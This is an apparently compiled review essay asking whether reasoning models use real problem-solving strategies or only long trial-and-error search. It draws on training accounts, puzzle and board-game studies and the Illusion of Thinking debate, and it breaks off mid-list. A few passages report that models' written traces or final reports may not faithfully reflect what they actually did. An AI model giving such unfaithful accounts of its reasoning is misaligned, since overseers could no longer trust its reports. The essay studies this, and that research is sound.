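# Do reasoning models use problem-solving strategies, or only long step-by-step search?

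## What is claimed about reasoning models, and the terms the claim uses

A reasoning model is a language model trained, mostly by reinforcement learning, to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Researchers call the text of those steps the reasoning trace, or the chain of thought. The first such model was OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek described the training of its own, DeepSeek-R1, in January 2025. Researchers agree that these models score far higher than earlier language models on competition mathematics and programming, but they disagree about how the models do it.

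OpenAI describes training as producing something like good problem-solving habits. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), its post announcing o1, says the model learns to correct its mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones, and "try a different approach when the current one isn't working." The post, which was written to launch a product, supports this with a handful of sample traces and gives no counts. By contrast, *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) examines traces from several leading models and argues that the models wander, skipping parts of the problem, going back to attempts that have already failed, and drawing conclusions that their own steps don't support. If that is right, a longer trace gives a model more attempts but doesn't improve its plan.

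The two sides had not come much closer by July 2026. In interviews for Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said that the company's model reasons "like a human would", while the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati proposed that such models perform "approximate retrieval" from their training text, which he places between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. They disagree partly about facts, but also in good part about the words "search", "strategy" and "metacognition", which have older and more exact meanings in psychology and computer science than they usually have in arguments about AI.

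### How developers train and use a reasoning model

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the fullest public account of the training. It starts with an experimental version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had no human-written reasoning to imitate. The training program gives a base language model a question with a checkable answer and samples 16 outputs. A fixed rule rewards each output if its final answer is correct (the number matches, or the code passes its test cases) and adds another reward if the reasoning and the answer are between the right markers. The program then compares the outputs by giving each one an "advantage" of (r − mean) / standard deviation, where r is the output's reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the 16 rewards.

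If four of the 16 answers are right, and right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, ignoring the format reward. Each right output then gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update makes the text of the right outputs more probable and the text of the wrong ones less probable, with limits on how far the model can shift at once. The DeepSeek team ran 10,400 training steps with 32 questions in each, and the model's score on AIME 2024, an American competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its traces also grew steadily longer, though the reward did not depend on length. The released DeepSeek-R1 went through further stages, including training on example traces in a more readable, conversational style.

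This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The reward depends only on the final answer and the format, so a trace that works backward from the goal gets the same reward as one that makes forty failed attempts first, if both end in the right number. A strategy can therefore increase the reward only indirectly, by making a right answer more likely within the length limit (32,768 tokens, or word fragments, for most of the run, and 65,536 near the end).

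*DeepSeek-R1* nevertheless credits the process with "advanced problem-solving strategies". The evidence in its main text is weaker than that phrase suggests. It consists of a sudden rise in the word "wait" during training and a sample trace in which the model stops halfway through an equation and starts again. This is good evidence that the model restarts, but a word count can't show whether the new approach was any better chosen than the old one.

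The model writes the trace before the answer. Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, reports that OpenAI advised customers to allow about 25,000 reasoning tokens for prompts that benefit from the model, and that it charges customers for these tokens but does not show them. OpenAI shows a model-written summary instead. Google DeepMind and Anthropic also withhold their raw traces, according to Quanta Magazine. Outside researchers therefore do most of their work on open models such as DeepSeek-R1, and their findings may not apply to the strongest commercial systems.

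### Two things that people call search

Search means trying steps and alternatives until one works. In the claim about reasoning models, this happens within a single text. The model writes a step, writes that the step fails, and writes another. This is usually called backtracking. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) describes it as sequential search, in which attempts follow one another in the same text.

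A different arrangement puts a program around the model. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) describes the common forms. In best-of-N sampling, the program collects N separate outputs and a second system, the verifier, picks the one with the highest score. In self-consistency, the program takes the answer that most of the outputs agree on. More elaborate programs branch at individual steps and explore a tree of partial solutions. OpenAI's published figures for o1 make it possible to separate the model's contribution from the program's. On AIME 2024, o1 averaged 74% with a single output per problem, 83% with a vote among 64 outputs, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 outputs. Its predecessor, GPT-4o, averaged 12%, so most of the improvement was already present with a single output.

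Many observers at first assumed that o1 ran a hidden tree search while answering. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*, a newsletter post by the researcher Nathan Lambert, argues, contrary to his own earlier guess, that o1 produces one long chain of thought and that search happens only during training, when many outputs are sampled and reinforcement learning strengthens those that earn reward. Lambert was inferring this from outside OpenAI. The DeepSeek-R1 team reported first-hand, in an appendix to its paper, that it tried tree search and dropped it.

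Lu and colleagues set a formal standard for good search in text. They describe a problem as a set of states, a rule for which states can follow which, a starting state and a set of goals. They count a trace as systematic if every move obeys the rule, the trace reaches a goal, and it contains no superfluous states, meaning ones that neither help reach a goal nor rule out a dead end. One trace they print falls far short of this standard because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, playing a game where it had to make 24 out of 12, 13, 2 and 8, tried 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 = 19 several times.

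They also give a mathematical argument for why wandering should matter more as problems get harder. In a tree of two-way choices with depth d, where m of the endpoints are solutions, a wandering solver omits one of the two branches at each choice with probability p. With q = 1 − p, they put the chance of finding at least one solution at 1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m. If p is 5% and there are ten solutions, the solver succeeds more than 99.9% of the time at depth 10, 57% at depth 50, and 6% at depth 100. The solver would therefore look nearly perfect on a benchmark of shallow problems. The formula is much simplified, since it treats the solutions as independent chances even though they share branches, and it leaves out checking, but the warning about easy benchmarks doesn't depend on these details.

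This definition has two problems as a test of the wider claim. It makes success part of being systematic, so a well-organised search that runs out of budget counts as wandering. A solver could also pass the test without any strategy, by going through the possibilities in order and never repeating one. Lu and colleagues claim that the models search badly, which is different from claiming that they *only* search. The second claim requires an explanation of what else a model could do.

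### What counts as a strategy

The classic list of problem-solving strategies comes from the mathematician George Pólya. In *How to Solve It* (1945), he divided problem solving into four phases: understand the problem, make a plan, carry it out, and look back over it. Planning is the hard part, and for that he supplied heuristics, mostly questions for a solver who is stuck. Do you know a related problem? Could you solve a simpler case first? Could you work backwards from what you want? A strategy in this sense is a general way of organising work on a problem, which the solver has a reason for choosing. The four phases are too coarse for studying transcripts because, as *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models* (2025) points out, each can include many different kinds of activity.

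Allen Newell and Herbert Simon made the idea exact enough to program. VanLehn (1988), in *Problem Solving and Cognitive Skill Aquisition*, reviews the theory from their 1972 book *Human Problem Solving*. A solver who has understood a puzzle has a starting state, a set of moves, and a test for whether a state is a solution. Forward chaining starts at the beginning and applies moves. Backward chaining starts at the solution and undoes them, which is possible only if there is one specific solution state and the moves can be undone. Means-ends analysis, the best-known of the methods, goes like this:

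1. List the differences between the current state and the goal.
2. Pick a move that would reduce them.
3. If something prevents that move, make removing the obstacle the new goal and go back to step 2. Otherwise make the move and start again.

VanLehn recorded a nine-year-old girl, Cathy, solving a river puzzle in a way that closely fits this procedure. Three men weighing 200, 120 and 80 pounds must cross in a boat that holds 200 pounds. All three start on the wrong bank, and the move that helps most is to send the two lighter men over. The heavy man should cross next, but the boat is on the far side, so the new goal is to get it back, and the lightest man sails it. After the heavy man crosses, the lightest man is on the wrong bank and the boat is again on the far side, so the 120-pound man brings it back and the two cross together. Cathy needed five crossings and never had to undo one. She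 got stuck briefly on the obstacle the method predicts, which is that someone has to sail the boat back.

Means-ends analysis is a kind of search, and it reduces to forward chaining when nothing ever prevents the chosen move. In VanLehn's general scheme, every search needs a way to choose the next move and a way to choose where to return after a failure, and it may also need rules of thumb to narrow the options. A strategy is a good way of doing these things, so strategy and search are not quite alternatives. Sceptics doubt that reasoning models have ways of doing them that are much better than habit and luck.

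The answer also depends on which methods count as strategies. *Time-Scaling Is What Agents Need Now* (2026) lists backtracking and generate-and-test (propose something, see if it works) among the basic strategies, next to means-ends analysis and working backwards. By that list the sceptical claim is false, since every reasoning model backtracks. The claim is only worth testing if backtracking counts as search and "strategy" means an approach that exploits something about the problem. Researchers who label traces already distinguish the two. In the instructions that *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) gives to a labelling model, backtracking requires a statement that an earlier step or approach failed, followed by a change of course. Backward chaining, or working backwards, requires an inference from the goal to what must hold at an earlier step.

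### A worked example: from 1 to 100

Start at 1 and reach 100 in the fewest moves, where each move either doubles the number or adds one. The obvious plan is to double for as long as possible, and it does badly: six doublings lead to 64, and then 36 additions are still to come. A solver that works forwards by trial has two options at every move. That makes 2^8 = 256 sequences of eight moves, and only two of them end at 100. (They differ in the first move, because doubling 1 and adding one to it both give 2.)

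The puzzle can also be worked backward from 100, where each move is either halving or subtracting one. An odd number can't be halved to give a whole number, so the only option is to subtract one. Delaying halving at an even number never helps, because subtracting twice and then halving takes three moves to reach a number that halving and then subtracting once reaches in two. Halving every even number and subtracting one from every odd number gives 100, 50, 25, 24, 12, 6, 3, 2, 1. This route takes eight moves and is found without trial and error, and the same argument proves that no shorter one exists.

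Working backwards suits this puzzle because the goal is a single, specific number and every move has an inverse. If the goal were any prime number above 90, there would be no single number to start from. The finished answer, 1, 2, 3, 6, 12, 24, 25, 50, 100, looks the same whether the solver got it by trial and error, by working backwards, or from memory.

In general, with b options at each step and a solution d steps away, forward search has about b^d sequences to try. A solver can also search forwards from the start and backwards from the goal until the two searches meet. Each search then goes only d/2 steps deep, so the total is about 2b^(d/2). For b = 4 and d = 12, that is 8,192 sequences, compared with 16.8 million for forward search alone.

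Working backwards all the way saves no search if each step has as many options as it does working forwards, because there are still b^d paths. In the number puzzle it saves nearly all the search, because whether the number is odd or even leaves one sensible option at each step. So the reason to work backwards depends on the particular problem, and the skill is largely in noticing that reason.

### Experts often work forwards

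*Expert and Novice Performance in Solving Physics Problems* (Larkin, McDermott and colleagues, 1980) found that physics experts tend to work forwards from the given quantities, while novices tend to work backwards from the unknown. This suggests that a trace with few or no backward steps can come from a good reasoner.

Suppose a problem asks how far a car travels if it starts from rest and accelerates at 3 metres per second squared for 4 seconds. A typical novice writes down an equation for distance, sees that it requires the average speed, looks for an equation for that, sees that it requires the final speed, and so arrives at the acceleration. An expert computes the final speed (12 metres per second), then the average speed (6), then the distance (24 metres). In *Models of competence in solving physics problems* (1980), the same four researchers built computer models of a more competent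 and a less competent solver. They attributed the difference to how each solver selects physical principles and how automatic applying a single principle has become.

The likely explanation is knowledge. According to *Expertise in Problem Solving*, experts respond to the deep structure of a problem and novices to its surface features. Somebody who recognises the type of problem already knows how to solve it. VanLehn summarises the hypothesis as expertise allowing one "to substitute recognition for search". However, the contrast in direction is less firmly established than its fame suggests. VanLehn's review finds it mainly between experts and people with only a few hours of training, while novices who had taken a college course used much the same general strategies as the experts. The contrast also doesn't hold in every subject. Trafton and Reiser report that novices learning the programming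 language LISP tend to reason forwards.

The absence of backward steps is therefore not in itself a weakness in a reasoning model. On a routine textbook problem, a model that has learned from thousands of similar ones may need them as little as a physicist does. Their absence is evidence of a weakness only on unfamiliar problems that the model can't solve by recognition, and whose structure gives a solver a reason to work backward from the goal.

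### Metacognition: monitoring and control

The psychologist John Flavell brought the word "metacognition" into general use in the 1970s for people's knowledge and regulation of their own thinking. In 1990, Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens distinguished an object level, where a person thinks about the problem, from a meta level, which represents that thinking. Monitoring is the flow of information up to the meta level, such as whether the work is going well or whether the person knows something. Control is the flow of instructions back down, such as to carry on, switch or stop. In the number puzzle, monitoring would be noticing at 64 that 36 additions are a lot, and control would be dropping that line and trying from 100 instead.

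Both parts are necessary, and people can know the mathematics without having them. VanLehn describes a 1981 study in which Alan Schoenfeld compared experts and novices on unusual mathematical problems that neither group could solve by routine, so both had to search. About once a minute, the experts commented on their direction or on how hard the next step was likely to be. The novices usually chose one approach and followed it for ten or twenty minutes without considering whether to abandon it. According to *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models*, Schoenfeld's students often failed because of poor metacognitive control, even though they had all the knowledge they needed.

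*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), which presents a scheme for labelling the steps in reasoning models' traces, defines self-monitoring as reviewing the reasoning so far and checking it for errors or inconsistencies. A model that rechecks a multiplication meets this definition. Schoenfeld's experts did something more demanding. They asked whether an approach was worth continuing even when every step in it was correct. A trace can contain many instances of "wait" and "let me check" without any such assessment of the approach.

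### Three versions of the claim

People who say that reasoning models have no real strategies may mean any of three things, and evidence against one may not refute the others.

The absence version of the claim is that strategies do not appear in the traces. One clear example would refute this if it is taken literally, such as an unprompted trace in which the model infers from the goal what must come before it. The milder version, that strategies are rare, is harder to refute. That requires counting how often strategies appear on problems where they would help, and comparing this with how often people use them on the same problems, since people may not often work backwards either. Even a count of zero would not show that the model uses no strategies, because it might do some of the work inside the network and write down only the result.

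The control version of the claim is that strategies do appear, but the model chooses them badly and fails to monitor them. The news site The Decoder reports a similar finding from an analysis of more than 170,000 traces, in which open models fell back on simple default strategies as tasks got harder. Correct answers would not refute this version, because trial and error with a large enough budget also produces them. Refuting it would take evidence that the model's approach changes with the problem. For example, the number puzzle can be reversed, so that the task is to get from 100 to 1 by halving and subtracting one, which makes forwards the easy direction. A model with good control would work backwards on the original puzzle and forwards on the reversed one, with no hint in either case. It would also give up on hopeless lines sooner than on promising ones.

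The causal version of the claim accepts that strategies appear in the text but denies that they produce the answer. Some experiments have already cast doubt on how closely traces reflect the computation behind them. To refute the causal version, a researcher has to alter the trace. For example, if a model working back from 100 has written that 25 is odd and so must come from 24, the researcher could change the 24 to 23 and let the model continue. If it goes on from 23 and ends with a route that contains the error, the written steps were producing the answer. An unchanged, correct answer is harder to interpret, since the model may have ignored the line or may have noticed the mistake and fixed it. These experiments also require access to the raw trace, which only the developers have for the leading commercial models.

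## How models search in puzzles and a board game

It is hard to tell from an ordinary reasoning trace whether a model searches systematically, because models word the same step in many ways and most problems have no standard procedure to compare the steps with. Lu and colleagues, who call reasoning models wanderers, therefore chose eight tasks that a textbook method can solve, including counting letters, listing the orderings of a set of numbers, and making 24 out of four numbers. They told each model to report its steps in a fixed notation so a program could compare the report with the correct sequence.

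By their definition, a systematic trace follows the rules, reaches a goal and contains only necessary states. A state is necessary if cutting any stretch of the trace that contains it would break the trace or lose a goal or a dead end. A dead end is a state, other than a goal, that doesn't lead directly to any unexplored state. A solver can therefore reach any number of dead ends and still be systematic, as long as each one rules something out.

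Invalid steps break the rules or bounds of the problem. For example, a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs had to count the letter h in an 80-character string. It skipped six letters near the end, continued well past the last character, and reported five h's instead of four.

Exploring the same ideas repeatedly uses up a model's tokens without adding information. QwQ-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had to make 24 from 12, 13, 2 and 8, for which one answer is 8 × (2 + 13 − 12). It went back and forth between the same two ideas 90 times, until it ran out of tokens. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* that DeepSeek-R1 similarly keeps returning to ways of framing a problem that it has already explored, which gets in the way of exploring others.

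An unfaithful conclusion is a final answer that doesn't match the trace. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried many combinations in the game of 24 but gave only a few of them when it had to list all its attempts.

Some of the errors in this catalogue have little to do with search. In another task, a model had to slide a window of five numbers along a list of 30 and report the largest number at each position. Its method was right, but it miscounted the list as 29 numbers and so reported 25 windows instead of 26. Unfaithful conclusions can also distort the audit, because the prompts ask for the fixed notation in the final answer, after the model has finished thinking. A model that searches well but reports badly can therefore be mistaken for one that wanders.

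Lu and colleagues measured how severe the problem is by asking models to list every distinct ordering of some numbers, which may include repeats. The list 1, 3, 1 has three orderings: 113, 131 and 311. All six models they tested, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, found a smaller share of the orderings as the number of orderings grew, and the small models got worse sooner. They ran the three smallest models ten times each but the three strongest only once, so it is uncertain exactly where the strong models begin to fail. Output length also limits the small models, because they could write only 32,768 tokens and eight different numbers have 40,320 orderings.

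They explain the sharp failure by noting that a wandering solver's omissions add up with depth. By their formula, a solver that omits a branch at 5% of its choices has only a 63% chance of finding a given solution at depth 10. It looks nearly perfect at that depth only if any one of several solutions is enough. Listing all the orderings requires every solution, so each omission leaves out an answer. The task can therefore expose poor search at sizes where an ordinary benchmark question, which needs only one right answer, would not.

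### Turning a trace into a tree of moves

In a board game, a player has to judge a move by imagining what follows, and there is no fixed procedure to report. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this with four-in-a-row in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*. Two players take turns placing a piece on any empty square of a board with four rows and nine columns, and the first to line up four pieces in any direction wins. The game is probably much rarer in training data than chess, so a model is less likely to remember good moves. Psychologists had also already studied how people play it.

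Twenty-seven models played a tournament of 1,404 games. Chen and colleagues analysed 9,696 traces, all from the 14 models whose full traces they could read, including versions of DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3, Kimi-K2 and GPT-OSS-120B.

They used GPT-5 as a judge to turn each trace into a tree. For example, a model might consider playing at (2,4), after which the opponent could reply at (1,3) or (2,2), and then consider playing at (0,3) instead. The tree then has two candidate moves at depth 1, and the first of them has two replies at depth 2. Each move by either player, called a ply, adds a level. They told the judge to include only moves that the trace names explicitly.

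To check the judge, a person transcribed 140 traces by hand, ten from each model. The person's and the judge's transcriptions agreed on the greatest depth in 98.6% of traces, on the number of candidate moves in 87.9%, and on the entire tree in 75.0%. Trees that differed typically did so by a single move. The judge was somewhat less accurate at greater depths, but it added about as many deep moves as it missed, so it didn't make the trees look shallower than they were.

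The models rarely looked far ahead. Their greatest search depth averaged between 1.00 and 3.48 plies, depending on the model, with a mean of 1.78 across models, which is less than a move and a reply. Models with larger search trees won more games, and GPT-OSS-120B built larger trees and won more often at a higher effort setting. The benefit seemed to come from considering more candidate moves. When Chen and colleagues included both depth and the number of candidates in one regression, the number of candidates predicted the win rate (p = 0.0025) but depth did not (p = 0.82). However, with only 14 models, and with depth and breadth rising together, they could easily have missed a modest effect of depth.

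### Which part of the tree decides the move

A model might write out a tree but not use it to choose its move. To test this, Chen and colleagues built simple mathematical players that use the tree in a trace to predict the model's move. All of them score a position by a weighted count of features, such as pieces near the centre and unblocked twos and threes in a row, and subtract the opponent's features. They differ in which positions they score.

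The full-tree player scores the positions at the ends of the tree and works back, assuming that each side picks its best option. This method, called minimax, is standard in game-playing programs. The myopic player scores only the position right after each candidate move. Suppose move A leads to a position worth 5 and move B to one worth 3. The trace also includes the opponent's replies, and the best reply lowers A to 1 and B to 2. The myopic player chooses A, and the full-tree player chooses B.

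The myopic player predicted moves better than the full-tree player for all 13 models with enough data. On turns where only one player was right, the myopic player was right 1,236 times and the full-tree player 512 times. Chen and colleagues also fitted a player that mixes the two, with a weight γ between 0 (myopic) and 1 (full-tree), and γ was near zero for every model. When they repeated the analysis with a more neutral set of features, γ was zero for ten models but 0.21, 0.23 and 0.44 for the other three (two of these were GPT-OSS-120B at different effort settings), so some models may give deeper moves a little weight.

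A myopic player can still respond to threats, because the score of a position right after a move already includes the opponent's threats. If the opponent has three in a row with an open end, a myopic player can see that it must block. The models that gave more weight to their opponents' threats won more often.

Chen and colleagues also edited the traces of three models, because predicting a model's choices well doesn't show what causes them. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to label each paragraph by the candidate move it discusses and how far ahead it goes. They then deleted some paragraphs and had the model choose again immediately, based on the remaining text.

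| What they deleted or put back | Turns on which the move changed, by model |
|---|---|
| Deleted the announcement of the decision | 0.0% to 2.1% |
| Also deleted everything about the chosen move | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% |
| Instead deleted the largest branch of a rejected move | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| Put back paragraphs naming only the chosen move | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% |
| Also put back paragraphs naming only the opponent's replies | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% |

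Deleting the paragraphs about the chosen move has a large effect, so the written reasoning does influence the choice. This counts against the simplest causal version of the sceptical claim. Chen and colleagues conclude from the last two rows that deep lookahead has a negligible effect, which slightly overstates the result. A paragraph that says a move "looks strong" counts as shallow because it names only the first move, even if the model reached that verdict by looking ahead. Putting that paragraph back would give the model the result of the deeper search without the working. The fitted players avoid this problem, but they depend on a scoring rule that the models may not use.

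People look much further ahead than the models. Earlier research on the same game estimated that people look four to six plies ahead, and further as they improve. It also predicted people's moves better by assuming that they use the search tree than by assuming that they choose myopically. But Chen and colleagues advise caution about the comparison, because researchers inferred the human trees from people's moves, whereas the models' trees contain only what the models wrote down. They add that people who are new to the game also search quickly and shallowly. Looking less far ahead may even be sensible for a model that loses track of the board after a few imagined moves.

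### The Illusion of Thinking

The best-known study in this argument came out a year earlier, in June 2025. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple, tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step:

- Tower of Hanoi: move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves.
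- Checker Jumping: swap n red and n blue checkers on a single line by slides and jumps, in (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- River Crossing: take pairs of actors and agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there too.
- Blocks World: rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

The researchers collected 25 answers for each puzzle size, allowed the main models up to 64,000 tokens, and checked every move with simulators. Ordinary language models did as well as the reasoning models or better on small puzzles, but reasoning models did clearly better on medium ones. On large puzzles, accuracy fell to almost zero for both kinds. In Tower of Hanoi, this happened at around eight disks, which take 255 moves.

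The traces also changed with difficulty. On easy puzzles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often found the solution early and then explored wrong ones. On medium puzzles, it found the solution late, after many wrong attempts, and on the hardest, it often stuck with an early mistake. Traces got longer as the puzzles grew, but near the point of collapse they became shorter again, even though most of the token budget remained. This doesn't fit the idea that the models simply keep trying until something works, because such a solver would write more on harder puzzles.

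In perhaps the most surprising result, Shojaee and colleagues put the solution method for Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so that the model only had to follow it. The model's accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size as it did without the method.

### Output limits, impossible puzzles and missing tools

Critics replied within days. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a short comment drafted largely by Claude Opus, argued that the models had hit limits on answer length. At about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens can hold the solution for at most 12 or 13 disks. Lawsen acknowledges that most models failed well before that, but suggests that they stopped to keep their answers short, citing an output that reads, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". When he asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks,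 four models did very well. However, he ran too few trials for firm statistics, and programs for this puzzle are so common that a model could write one from memory.

Stopping early can't be the whole explanation. In a revised version of *The Illusion of Thinking*, the Apple team reports that with eight disks the first wrong move typically comes at around move 40, long before length could be a problem. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the length explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, each time starting from the position it had reached. It still failed at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, struggling from four disks on. In most of these runs they made no illegal moves but moved disks back and forth without finishing, much like the loops that Lu and colleagues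 describe.

A more likely explanation is that a small chance of error on each move adds up. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, point out that a solver with a chance p of getting each move right completes m moves with probability p^m. If p is 99%, the solver succeeds 28% of the time with seven disks, 8% with eight and less than 1% with nine. The collapse looks sudden because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. But a constant error rate doesn't fit all the results. At 99% accuracy per move, the solver would succeed only 73% of the time with five disks, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect. Claude also made its first mistake earlier with 12 disks than with ten.

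*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports the idea with a better-controlled test. It varies only the number of moves requested. The puzzle always has ten disks, labelled in random order so that a memorised solution won't work. As the number of moves grows, accuracy collapses in the same way, and the results fit a formula for how random errors accumulate.

Lawsen noticed a simpler flaw in River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues had included cases with six or more pairs and a boat that held three people, which have no solution. They later restricted the puzzle to fewer than six pairs, and replied that most models already failed at three pairs, where the solution takes 11 moves. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran the puzzle using only solvable cases, ten times each. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble when the boat held two people, as in the three-pair case, or when it held four,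 even with 100 pairs. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat that held three.

Moving 100 pairs in a four-seat boat is easier than moving five pairs in a three-seat boat, because one pair can stay in the boat and take another pair over on each trip, so that no actor is ever without their agent. This takes 100 pairs across in 197 crossings and requires no search. No method this simple works with three seats. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the number of possible arrangements of people and boat, legal or not, as 2^(2n+1) for n pairs, which is 2,048 for five pairs and about 3 × 10^60 for 100. Gemini can't have searched through the larger number, so it must have used a shortcut, which it either worked out or remembered.

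Khan and colleagues objected mainly that the models had no tools. Without them, OpenAI's o4-mini failed the puzzle with five pairs and a boat for three, and it sometimes declared solvable puzzles impossible. When it could run Python code, it solved the same puzzle with a breadth-first search, which tries all positions one move away, then all positions two moves away, and so on. With 20 pairs and a boat for four, its first plan failed when it ran a simulation, and it switched to another method that worked. The Apple team replies that allowing tools would not show how well a model can reason by itself. That is a fair defence of the experiment, but it also means that the collapse is weak evidence about what a model can do with a computer.

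Newer models still do worse without tools, and their accuracy still collapses when problems require enough steps, though perhaps at a greater depth than before. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested two frontier models, called Sol and Opus, on problems that differ from Apple's puzzles and have an adjustable number of dependent steps. Without tools, each model solved 3 of 100 problems at depth 127, and at depth 255 one solved 1 and the other solved none. When they could write and run code, accuracy in one of the deep tests was 88%.

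### Poor search or a missing strategy

A solver lacks a strategy if there is a shortcut it can follow when told but doesn't find unaided. By that test, the collapse on Tower of Hanoi isn't evidence of a missing strategy, because the models failed to carry out the method even when they were given it. In *LEAD* (2026), the prompt contains the best method, and the model must write both its next move and the resulting position. This makes it possible to distinguish choosing a wrong move from losing track of the disks.

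River Crossing with a boat for three is better evidence of poor search. Five pairs give only 2,048 arrangements, few enough to go through in order. o4-mini wrote a correct program to do this but didn't do it reliably in text. The task of listing all orderings also suggests poor search, because any strategy requires writing out every ordering. In both cases poor bookkeeping may explain much of the failure, and a longer trace would give a model more to keep track of.

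Four-in-a-row is harder to classify because working back from the ends of a game tree is both a method and a kind of search. The models wrote down many of the moves they would need for it but mostly didn't use the deeper ones. This fits the control version of the sceptical claim, in which models have useful ways of working but apply them badly. It doesn't fit the absence version, and neither does Gemini's success with 100 pairs. None of these experiments shows a model missing a shortcut it could have followed. Tests that offer a better strategy alongside plain trial and error are designed to detect this.

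## What reinforcement learning adds: a number game and a count of mathematical heuristics

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards strengthens a strategy only if the model already tries it sometimes and gets more right answers when it does. A model's habits before training therefore matter a good deal, as does which of them the training kept.

### Two small models play Countdown

In Countdown, a player combines a few given numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach a target. If the target is 99 and the numbers are 4, 6, 7 and 25, a player who starts from the target will notice that 99 is one less than 100, and that 25 × 4 = 100. The player then needs to subtract one using the 6 and the 7, which gives 25 × 4 + 6 − 7 = 99. A player with no plan has 7,680 expressions to choose from, although many are equivalent. There are 24 ways to order the four numbers,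 64 ways to fill the three gaps between them with any of the four operations, and 5 ways to place the brackets.

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, trained two base models of about the same size, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, on this game. Both went through 250 steps of the same reinforcement learning, which gave a reward of 1 for a right answer and a bonus of 0.1 for the right format. A response could have at most 1,024 tokens, enough for perhaps a hundred short attempts. Both models did badly at first. Around step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and its accuracy started to climb. Qwen finished at about 60% accuracy and Llama at about 30%.

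To explain the gap, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini count four behaviours in the models' outputs: backtracking, verification (checking an intermediate result), subgoal setting (naming an intermediate result to aim for) and backward chaining (working back from the target, for example by noting that reaching 75 requires a number divisible by one of its factors). Before any training on the game, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama, and more often than even Llama-3.1-70B, which is over twenty times Qwen's size.

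Qwen's improvement coincided mainly with more verification and backtracking, which are parts of search. Late in training it also stopped writing comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and tried one combination after another until one worked. This is close to what sceptics say reasoning models do in general. A model that does this is not counted as verifying, even if it still compares each result with the target.

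### Priming with right and wrong examples

Qwen and Llama differ in many ways, so the comparison can't show that the four behaviours caused the gap. Gandhi and colleagues therefore tried to give Llama the behaviours before reinforcement learning began. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write solutions to Countdown games that used backtracking alone, backtracking with one of the other behaviours, or all four. They fine-tuned the models on 1,000 solutions of one kind and then ran the same reinforcement learning as before. Llama then improved about as much as Qwen had, or more.

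Two control conditions tested whether the extra length was enough. One used examples with an empty chain of thought, and the other used placeholder tokens to match the length of the real examples. Llama stayed at 30% to 35% in both.

Examples that all ended in a wrong answer worked as well as the original set. They still contained the routine of trying a combination, checking it and going back, which Llama had evidently lacked, and the later training rewarded the model for right answers anyway.

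When the examples contained all four behaviours, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification but weakened backward chaining and subgoal setting. Each of the weakened behaviours persisted when the examples combined it only with backtracking. Gandhi and colleagues think that the behaviours training favours depend heavily on the task. Countdown may be too small a game for backward chaining to justify the tokens it uses, since half of the games had only three numbers, which make just 192 expressions. Every set of examples that taught any behaviour included backtracking, so the experiment doesn't show what backward chaining can do by itself.

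The behaviours may come from pretraining text. In a sample of 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical web text, backtracking and verification were infrequent. The researchers picked out documents that contained the behaviours, had a larger model rewrite them as questions with worked thoughts and answers, and continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of the rewritten text. After reinforcement learning, this Llama did about as well as Qwen. Another Llama, trained on the same amount of mathematical text with few of the behaviours, improved only a little.

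### Eleven families of heuristics

Countdown needs hardly any mathematics, and four behaviours are a short list beside Pólya's. Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPE of Thinking*, use a longer list from research on mathematics teaching. Their scheme, SHAPE, has eleven families of heuristics:

- changing the form of the problem, for instance from words to a diagram
- reinterpreting an object in it
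- introducing notation or auxiliary objects
- classifying the problem or rephrasing its goal
- simplifying it temporarily
- splitting it into cases
- arguing by contradiction
- using an analogy or a known theorem
- trying particular values or exploiting symmetry
- working backwards
- verifying and looking back, which includes backtracking

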